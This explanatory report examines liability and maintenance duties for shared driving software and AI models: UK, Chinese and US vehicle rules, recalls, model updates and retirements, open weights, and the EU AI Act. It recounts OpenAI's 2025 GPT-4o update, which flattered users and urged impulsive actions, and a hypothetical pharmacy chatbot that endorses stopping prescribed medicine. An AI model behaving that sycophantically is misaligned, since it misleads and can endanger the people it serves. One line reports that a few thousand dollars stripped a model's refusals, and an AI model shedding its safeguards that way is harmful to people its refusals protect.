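In Great Britain, a software company can be responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives, instead of the manufacturer. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which takes on this responsibility. The entity will typically be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving software, according to *Liability to Licensing* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. An earlier definition from BSI (2023), the British standards body, also mentions a joint venture between the two.

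This flexibility is useful because the legal duty can go to the firm that can correct the software. A software company in this role would need the carmaker to tell it about any change to the brakes, steering or sensors, which is the opposite of the problem a carmaker would have.

The entity must ensure that its vehicles continue to meet the standard for self-driving after the government grants the authorisation. It must also be of good repute and in good financial standing. Simmons & Simmons describe these conditions as broadly drafted, but the conditions would exclude an informal group of volunteers. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, so it can act quickly against a firm that lets its software deteriorate.

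Most of this system does not operate yet. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. In June the government published a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on ten draft safety principles for judging applications. It closed on 9 September. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to its summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

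### Driver assistance in China

Neither Regulation 185 nor Britain's authorisation system covers driver assistance, in which a person must keep watching the road. The UN has a separate rule for it, Regulation 171. China has made driver assistance a priority, and 70% of new passenger cars there now have systems that combine steering and speed control, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

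On 25 February 2025, China's industry ministry and its market regulator issued a joint notice on cars with driver assistance and wireless updates. It covers permission to sell, updates and recalls together (CMS, *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*). Combining them is sensible because a carmaker that can change its software remotely might otherwise repair a dangerous defect without telling anyone it existed.

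Chinese authorities may also see more of the software than European authorities do. DLA Piper's *China* (2026), a note on data exports, refers to source code for defect-fixing update packages that companies have filed with the market regulator. If companies must file the code itself, they are giving the regulator much more than the records that Regulation 156 requires. A carmaker could easily file open-source code, but it would need the supplier's cooperation to file closed code.

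China's mandatory national standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that work in a single lane, work across several lanes, or follow a navigation route. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists rules on data recording, the manufacturer's safety guarantees, interaction with the driver, and user instructions and training. The training rules are a good addition because a carmaker that must train its customers cannot rely only on a warning to stay alert, such as the one comma.ai gives its users.

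### American recalls and shared parts

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of obtaining type approval, and NHTSA deals with safety defects mainly through recalls. Under the federal rule in CustomsMobile's *Defect and noncompliance responsibility*, a vehicle's manufacturer is responsible for defects in the vehicle and its original equipment. A company that makes replacement equipment is responsible for defects in that equipment, which is why NHTSA's classification of comma.ai's first product mattered.

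If only one vehicle manufacturer uses a defective part, either that manufacturer or the supplier can file the defect report, and the filing counts for both. If several use it, the supplier must report on the part and each manufacturer must report on its own vehicles, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The vehicle manufacturers still have to carry out the recall and repair the defect, according to an older NHTSA letter.

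Requiring both reports makes sense because the supplier knows which batches are faulty and who bought them, while each manufacturer knows which vehicles contain them. But the requirement does not ensure that the companies report together or agree on the size of the problem, as the BorgWarner recalls showed.

The recalls of Takata's airbags were far larger. The inflators, which fill the airbags in a crash, could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. By January 2021, about 67 million inflators from 19 vehicle manufacturers were under recall, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). The manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million, leaving about 17 million. The explosions had killed eighteen people in the United States.

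At first each manufacturer obtained and distributed replacement parts on its own. In November 2015 NHTSA began coordinating the recalls so that the most dangerous vehicles would get parts first, and it retained an independent monitor to help oversee them. It had already started collecting repair figures every two weeks instead of every three months, according to Timian, an NHTSA official. Two years into the coordinated programme, the manufacturers had replaced only 43% of the faulty inflators, according to Krisher's Associated Press article *Report Shows Takata Recall Still Moving Slowly*.

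Finding the owners also took a lot of work. Some manufacturers sent people from door to door, and eleven offered repairs at the owner's home, according to NHTSA's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*. By December 2020, one manufacturer had completed over 90% of its repairs, but about six had not yet reached 70%.

NHTSA supervised some recalls poorly. Good Morning America reported that the government's Inspector General examined 36 Takata recall reports and found that over 40% of the initial versions lacked required information. NHTSA rarely told the manufacturers that anything was missing.

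When the airbag maker Takata went bankrupt in 2017, vehicle manufacturers still had to repair their cars. If the duty had belonged only to Takata, owners might have had nobody to replace their airbags. This is a strong argument for making the firm that sells the finished product responsible for recalls.

Correcting a defect in shared driving software would be cheaper than replacing faulty airbag inflators in one respect, because nobody would have to manufacture millions of parts and many cars could receive the fix wirelessly. But each carmaker would still have to find the affected versions, adapt the fix and test it, as phone makers do with Android. Tracing a software defect could also be harder, because an integrator may have rewritten the faulty code or copied it into another program, while an inflator is the same part in every car.

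### A company that deploys Autoware

A company that runs shuttle buses on Autoware could fit this system well, because it has staff who can answer an auditor's questions and money to pay for tests. It could seek approval as the vehicle's manufacturer or, in Britain, apply to become the self-driving entity. Autoware's licence would not reduce the company's duties to the regulator.

Doing the work would be more difficult. Suppose that Autoware's developers publish a fix for the software that plans the bus's path. The company has to learn what the fix changes, which other packages it affects and whether the earlier tests still apply. A commercial supplier could contract to provide this information, but volunteers have normally made no such promise. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European trade body for automotive suppliers,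 lists "lifecycle safety evidence" among the products that the new UN rules should help its members bring to market.

| What the company needs | From a commercial supplier | From an open-source project |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the exact code in each bus | The supplier can provide version records | The public code history shows each change, but the company must track its own alterations |
| An explanation of each update | A contract can require one, though the supplier may hide details | Engineers can read the change, but its author may not know how it affects this bus |
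| Test results | The company can buy them | The project may publish general tests; the company must test its own vehicle |
| Warning of dangerous faults | A contract can set a deadline | Developers may announce a fault, but may not know who uses the code |
| Fixes for old versions | A contract can cover an agreed period | Developers may support only recent versions |

Open code solves one of the problems described in the British paper on separate approval, because nobody can withhold code that is already public. But it does not help when the information a company needs does not exist. If no volunteer has measured how the new planning software behaves on wet roads, the company cannot find out by reading the code.

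Volunteers can still be very helpful, as Autoware's developers were with the fault at roundabouts. But a named firm has to know that somebody will fix the next fault, even if it is in a version that the project abandoned years ago. Regulation 156 requires the documents behind an approval to remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, and few volunteers can say whether they will still be working on the project then.

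The company can employ its own engineers to maintain the version of Autoware in its buses, which gives it control but means it must merge later fixes itself. Or it can pay another firm for a supported version with test results, a safety manual and a promise of updates. The second option seems better for a small operator, because the supporting firm could spread the cost over several customers and would have a commercial reason to warn all of them about a fault that one discovers.

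Without such a firm, the American reporting rules may leave a gap. If five bus manufacturers used the same faulty release of Autoware, each would have to report its own vehicles once it had identified the defect. An equipment manufacturer must report defects in the shared part, but a foundation that gives away code probably would not count as one. The first company to find the fault might therefore report it correctly, while the other four would not learn of it until NHTSA published the recall.

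### A driver who installs openpilot

When a motorist installs openpilot, no company is responsible for the combined system. The carmaker is responsible for the car it sold, but it did not choose the device. comma.ai is responsible for defects in its device, but the motorist may be running a fork of the software whose maintainers may sell nothing. The motorist makes the final choice of car, device and software, but has no duty under these rules to test them together or report faults.

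A European inspector might not notice that a car uses openpilot. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect a car's software identification numbers, or its software versions, against unauthorised modification. But openpilot runs on its own device, so the factory software could still show the approved version while openpilot steered the car.

The British Act would not fill this gap. openpilot needs an attentive driver, so a car using it could not qualify as self-driving and would have no self-driving entity. China's new standard relies on guarantees from the vehicle manufacturer, which cannot sensibly guarantee software that an owner adds later.

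American law comes closest to covering add-on driving devices because it has a separate category for replacement equipment. If NHTSA's investigation found a safety defect in comma.ai's devices, the company could have to remedy them. A corrected version of openpilot would not automatically reach devices running its fork FrogPilot, so NHTSA would have to decide whether comma.ai had done enough by publishing it. A stricter remedy would lock the devices to software comma.ai has tested. comma.ai could then reasonably answer for everything on its devices, but owners could no longer freely install forks.

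## Changing and withdrawing AI models that other firms depend on

A firm that builds a product on a hosted AI model often has limited control over when the model changes. The provider may alter the model overnight, and the product then behaves differently even though nobody at the firm has touched it. The provider may also retire the model, in which case the product stops working. A firm that downloads the weights avoids both problems, but it has to fix any faults in its copy itself.

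### One fault in three kinds of release

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on another company's model, and the model agrees too readily with customers who want to stop taking a prescribed medicine. How long the fault lasts depends on how the pharmacy gets the model.

Some API model names always point to the provider's latest version. A pharmacy whose chatbot uses one of these names gets the correction for a fault as soon as the provider makes it, along with any other changes. Other names point to a frozen version, usually marked with a date. The provider would normally put the correction in a new version and leave the frozen one unchanged, so the fault persists until the pharmacy tests the new version and switches to it. If the pharmacy downloaded the model's weights, the developer cannot see the chatbot's conversations and may never hear of the problem.

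| | Moving name | Frozen version | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the fault | The provider, from many customers' requests and complaints; the pharmacy, from its own customers | The same parties | The pharmacy; the developer only if someone reports it |
| Who can fix the model | The provider | The provider, by releasing a new version | The developer, in a new release; the pharmacy, in its own copy |
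| How fast | Hours or days | As long as the pharmacy takes to test and switch | As long as the pharmacy takes to retrain or replace its copy |
| What the fix may break | Anything in the chatbot, without warning | The same things, but the pharmacy can test first | The same things, plus any fine-tuning the pharmacy has done |

In all three cases the pharmacy can also rewrite its instructions to the model, filter the answers or switch the chatbot off. These are often the quickest measures, and the pharmacy can take them without the provider.

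### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. It had begun releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

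The episode lasted about five days, whereas an Android fix typically took over a month to reach American phones after Google's public bulletin. OpenAI could act this fast because it had kept the old version and ran every copy of the new one itself.

Several changes in OpenAI's update had each looked beneficial but may have combined badly. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement, and released the update anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

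Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on an outage. But customers are slower to notice that a model has become too agreeable than to notice an outage, because the model still answers every request.

Most people used the faulty version in ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. OpenAI also sold API access to ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, so integrators using that name presumably received the update too. They could have noticed the change only from the model's answers. They could not restore the earlier version under the same name, though they could have switched to a dated version of GPT-4o.

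A general benchmark would probably not have revealed the fault, since OpenAI's own tests did not. The pharmacy might do better to test the model with a few hundred questions based on its own customers' conversations, including some from people who want to stop their medication. It could run this test every day and have a pharmacist review any answers that change.

### How updates change a model's answers

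An update can improve a model on average and still make it worse at particular tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions that tested specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They put every question to each model 50 times, because a model's answers can vary between attempts. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

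| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
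| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

As a check, Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels on the answers 1,000 times and then found practically no reliable changes. The shifts in the table are therefore real, but they may be larger than a typical integrator would see, because Xu and Wu picked tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Answers to routine questions about a pharmacy's opening hours would probably change much less.

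The instructions score fell almost entirely because of formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.9 points when the official checker required exact compliance, but only 0.04 points when it allowed small differences in format. A person reading the answers would hardly notice these differences, but a program that expects a dose in a fixed format might reject them.

Integrators often write detailed instructions to make a model more predictable, but these can backfire when the model changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested six model families on judging whether a document is relevant to a search. Small updates could leave the judgements fairly stable, but major new versions caused severe losses. In nearly all families, a prompt with a detailed marking scheme produced more of these losses than a simpler one.

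An integrator that could predict which of its cases an update will damage could test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a predictive signal in open-weight models, including Qwen and Llama, and found none that worked across updates. The pharmacy therefore has to test a broad range of cases.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends a "compatibility gate", an automatic check that blocks a new version if it fails the integrator's own safety and performance standards. This is good advice for a firm that uses a frozen version, but a firm that uses a moving name, which the provider can point to a new version, cannot block the change this way because its customers are already using the new version when the tests begin.

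### Checking whether a frozen model has changed

Integrators mostly have to trust the provider not to change a frozen version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and some APIs reveal the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first fragment of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers looked for shifts well beyond an endpoint's normal variation. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

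Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models hosted by other companies, whose users might reasonably have expected more stability. None affected the 19 OpenAI models. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

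The method cannot show whether a change is harmful, or whether the host altered the model or only the software that runs it. Only 23% of the models reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents an alternative that uses only the model's replies, and demonstrates it on 131 hosted models. The pharmacy could use either method to decide when to rerun its tests.

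*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found that models sold under the same name behaved differently from one host to another, and that some hosts were much more stable than others. Evidence gathered on one host may therefore not apply to another, even if both advertise the same open weights.

### How much notice integrators get

A frozen version lasts only until the provider retires it. The minimum notice varies greatly between companies.

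| Company | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, possibly two weeks for previews | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, ends 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: announced 23 November 2026, ends 22 January 2027 |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models; two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google moved the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026 |
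| DigitalOcean, a cloud host | 14 days, though it may follow the developer's dates for models from OpenAI and Anthropic | |

OpenAI allows itself to give less than its published minimum of six months' notice when safety or compliance requires it. This exception is sensible, since six months would be far too long to keep a dangerous model running. But on 14 October 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027, and it gives no reason in its list of retirements. Integrators that had planned around the six-month minimum got only three months' notice.

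When OpenAI shuts down a model, the fine-tuned versions of that model shut down too. The integrator must then repeat its fine-tuning on a newer model, but from 6 January 2027 OpenAI will no longer let customers start fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform.

Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to keep its newest models available for about a year after release. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock and on Google's managed service. A year is short for a safety-critical product. A carmaker that relied on a hosted model might have to replace and retest it many times while its cars were still on the road.

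Many integrators do not use the notice they get. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Only 27% of the late changes came within a month of the shutdown.

Coders who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs to working products and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure. Kim's search terms included an error message that developers would mostly see after a shutdown, which may have inflated the 82%. The study covers only public code, so large companies with private code may be better prepared.

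In 8% of the genuine cases, the integrator's software hid the error and kept running. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The same fault would be much more dangerous in the pharmacy's chatbot, which might give a stock answer to a question about an overdose. An integrator should make its product stop visibly when the model does not respond.

Longer notice seems to help projects switch on time. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice was associated with roughly 60% lower odds of switching late. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice and only 13% late changes, but developers may have planned ahead because leaving it meant rewriting their programs. GPT-4's vision preview had six months' notice, yet 97% of the matched changes were late. Giving longer notice still puts few of a provider's customers at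 risk, because only 8% of the projects moved to a competitor. Kim also suggests putting a warning in the API's responses so that it reaches the running software, since an emailed notice might go to a former contractor.

### Why old weights persist

As with forks of openpilot, releasing a corrected version of an open-weight model does not update existing copies. A fork's maintainers can often copy a few corrected lines of code into their own version. But correcting a model and fine-tuning it may each alter billions of parameters, so an integrator usually has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result again.

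A correction may also have to pass through several developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads from Hugging Face go to models derived from other derived models, such as a fine-tuned version of a fine-tuned model. If a developer in the middle has lost interest, the correction doesn't reach the models built on theirs.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many products run outdated weights. Hugging Face counts downloads, but *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that a company may download a model once and then serve it to any number of customers, while automated tests may download another model repeatedly without anyone using it. Download counts broadly agree with other measures of popularity, but they cannot show whether a firm that downloaded a faulty version two years ago has since replaced it.

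When a developer reports a fault in a model, Hugging Face could alert the maintainers of the models descended from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes tags that link a fine-tuned model to its parent, which the site could use to find these descendants. The alerts would miss untagged models and anything that runs privately.

A host can also delete a model from its site, which prevents new downloads there but does not affect existing copies. In August 2024, Runway removed its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Other users uploaded the same weights, so people could still download them. Deletion may still protect careful integrators, who would probably ask why the model had been removed.

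### American firms and Chinese models

A US congressional investigation has shown how hard it can be to find the models inside other firms' products. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article in The Record, summarised their main warning that if these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

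That timescale comes from an analogy in the foreword, where the chairs describe how Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". The delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it might need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

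A single firm could therefore probably replace its models within months. Removing them from the whole economy could still take years, because somebody would first have to find them. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the preceding year, according to the chairs' report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so a search of their invoices would not have revealed the models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

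The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. The list would be useful even without the ban. If a developer announced a dangerous fault in one of its models, a hospital would need this information to know whether its software was affected.

The report also shows how easily others can undo a developer's safety work. An estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, from about 95% to 3–6%.

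### The case for holding the weights

The same lack of outside control protects an integrator from its provider. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. If Alibaba changed its terms for future models or stopped publishing them, Airbnb's existing copies would still work. Airbnb can replace them once it has tested something better.

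Users of hosted models depend on the provider's goodwill. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after some paying users objected that they needed more time. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February. Popular demand kept GPT-4o available for a few more months, but a small firm with an unusual product could not count on the same treatment.

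Keeping the exact model also matters to anyone who has to investigate what it did. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 scientific papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, the providers had shut down all the closed models used in 1,348 of those papers, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. An accident investigator might face the same obstacle if a hosted model contributed to an injury. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, which would help if it also gave investigators access. An integrator with its own copy can rerun the model on the original inputs without asking anyone.

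Being able to repair an open-weight model is a limited advantage for a small firm. The pharmacy could fine-tune its copy to stop endorsing customers' decisions to give up their medicine, but it would need people who know how to do this, and the change might damage other answers. Most small firms would do better to pay a host to run the model and a specialist to maintain it. The contract with the host should specify the exact weights and software settings, given how often Chauvin and colleagues suspected hosts of changing open-weight models. Because the weights are open, the pharmacy can check that the host follows the contract by running the published files elsewhere and comparing the answers.

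## Legal duties along the AI model supply chain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 splits legal duties between the developer that makes a model, the integrator that turns it into a product and the organisation that uses the product. European car law, by contrast, makes one firm answer for the whole vehicle. Splitting the duties works reasonably well while each party keeps to its own task. It becomes difficult when an integrator changes the model or its purpose, because someone must then decide whether the integrator has taken over the developer's duties.

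### Model providers, system providers and deployers

The Act calls a foundation model a general-purpose AI model. The indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is whether a model took more than 10²³ operations (arithmetic steps) to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. The speech company in Brown's example of the lung X-ray tool might therefore have no duties as a model provider, although its errors could end up in a patient's report.

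The model provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free. A developer that uploads a model to Hugging Face remains the provider, and Hugging Face does not become one. If a developer clearly rules out use in the EU but an integrator sells a product containing the model there, the integrator becomes the model's provider.

A system provider builds a usable product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A deployer uses such a product in its work. One company can have several roles. For example, a pharmacy chain that builds its own chatbot on another firm's model is both the chatbot's provider and its deployer.

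| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and integrators, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same, plus evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, document and test the system, design it for human oversight, complete a conformity assessment before sale and monitor the system afterwards |
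| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs and report dangers |

"Systemic risk" refers to the dangers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on how it is used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as exam scoring, credit scoring, software that sorts CVs, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Most chatbots are not high-risk, so their providers have few duties beyond telling people they are talking to a machine. The pharmacy's chatbot might become high-risk if the chain offered it as a source of personal medical advice, because it could then count as a medical device.

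The Act largely excludes cars from this scheme and leaves AI in vehicles to the type-approval rules, which are supposed to adopt similar requirements eventually.

### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It also postponed Article 25 of the Act, which sets out when an integrator becomes a provider.

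| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

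The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Firms were going to need technical standards to show that they complied, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The bodies published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

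The delay was understandable, but it means that an integrator that builds a recruitment tool on a model has no high-risk duties under the Act for another year, even though the model's developer already has to describe the model to integrators.

High-risk systems that are on sale before the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor therefore has a reason not to redesign an old system, even if doing so would make it safer. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

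### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write documentation for regulators or integrators. If they are based outside the EU, they also do not need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about either subject.

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer may not charge for the model, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. The European Commission accepts licence conditions about attribution and about sharing altered versions on similar terms, but no other restrictions on use.

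The MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1 meets the exemption's licence condition, but Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 appears to fail it because Meta forbids dangerous uses. A developer thus loses the exemption by telling customers not to use its model for weapons, and it is strange for a safety law to favour developers that make no such request.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. This limit is sensible because the main argument for the exemption is that openness already gives integrators much of the information they need, and integrators cannot learn from published weights how the developer tested for dangerous abilities. The developer of a powerful open-weight model must also reduce the model's systemic risks, and it has to do most of that work before release because it cannot recall copies afterward.

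### How an integrator becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, sets out three ways another firm can become the provider of a high-risk system. The firm can put its own name on the system, though a contract may allocate the duties differently. It can make a substantial modification to the system. Or it can give a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk.

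A company can change an AI system's purpose without doing any technical work on the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends a job description and a batch of CVs through the API with a standard instruction, and returns a ranked shortlist. This change of purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, even though it has not retrained anything.

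That is a fair result, because the company chose to let the model rank people and can test how well it does so. The boundary is less clear when nobody makes such a choice. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills but still rank the candidates themselves. If this use made the employer a provider, many ordinary offices would need a conformity assessment.

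An AI agent could end up in a high-risk use that nobody planned. Schnurr argues that Article 25 suits deliberate decisions better than purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and all three would gain from a narrow reading of the article, but the problem is real. An employer could reasonably be expected to restrict what an agent may do with personnel files, and the law could require this without treating the employer as the maker of a recruitment system.

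A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the original provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A retailer that buys a tool for ranking shop applicants, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, has probably made a substantial modification. Harder cases include routine retraining on the latest year of applications and a vendor update that replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Vendors can influence whether a change counts by assessing a wide range of future changes at the start, which saves their customers from reassessing the system later.

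The rule also applies to one system at a time. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program's estimate of surgical risk sets the alarm threshold in another program that monitors patients on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program, as its assessment allowed, which makes the program more accurate. The ward program may miss patients whose condition is worsening, because its settings were based on the old scores. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification. The hospital is best placed to notice the problem, but only if the first vendor tells it about the update.

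### What the original provider still owes

Once an integrator becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer has that role but must still cooperate. The 2026 amendments specify that cooperation includes supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Without these additions, an integrator could become responsible for a system it was unable to examine.

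The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious providers have reason to include this term in every contract. The recruiting company in the earlier example would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under this provision to the information it needs.

The European Commission has tried to limit a similar tactic, in which a provider rules out high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the provider would be treated as having intended those uses, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary on the law blog datalawgy. The draft came out in May 2026, and the Commission took comments until 23 June, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines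 after delays*.

Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model, tool or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider will get. This rule would cover the speech company in Brown's example, even though its model is too narrow to count as general-purpose. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

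It is hard to see how this rule could work for a model that anyone can download. The developer does not know which of its users are building medical devices, and a small medical firm that asks for a contract may get no reply. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the open-source exemption, which frees many of the same developers from writing documentation for integrators. The 2026 law nevertheless made failure to cooperate or to sign an agreement punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller firms.

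### The one-third test for modified models

Article 25 applies to finished systems. A firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may also become the provider of the new model, but the Act does not specify when. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the firm's changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a difference if the firm used more than a third as many computing operations as went into training the original model.

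Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The line for anyone who modifies it is:

*3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations*

An integrator that fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations has used a thousandth of that amount, so it does not become the model's provider. That is still a large fine-tuning run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10²² operations would cover about 17 billion tokens. A small firm fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens of its own customer conversations would use about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

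If an integrator does not know how much computing power went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold.

| Original model | Line if the integrator knows the original figure | Line if it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| No systemic risk, trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations | 3 × 10²⁴ | About 3.3 × 10²² |

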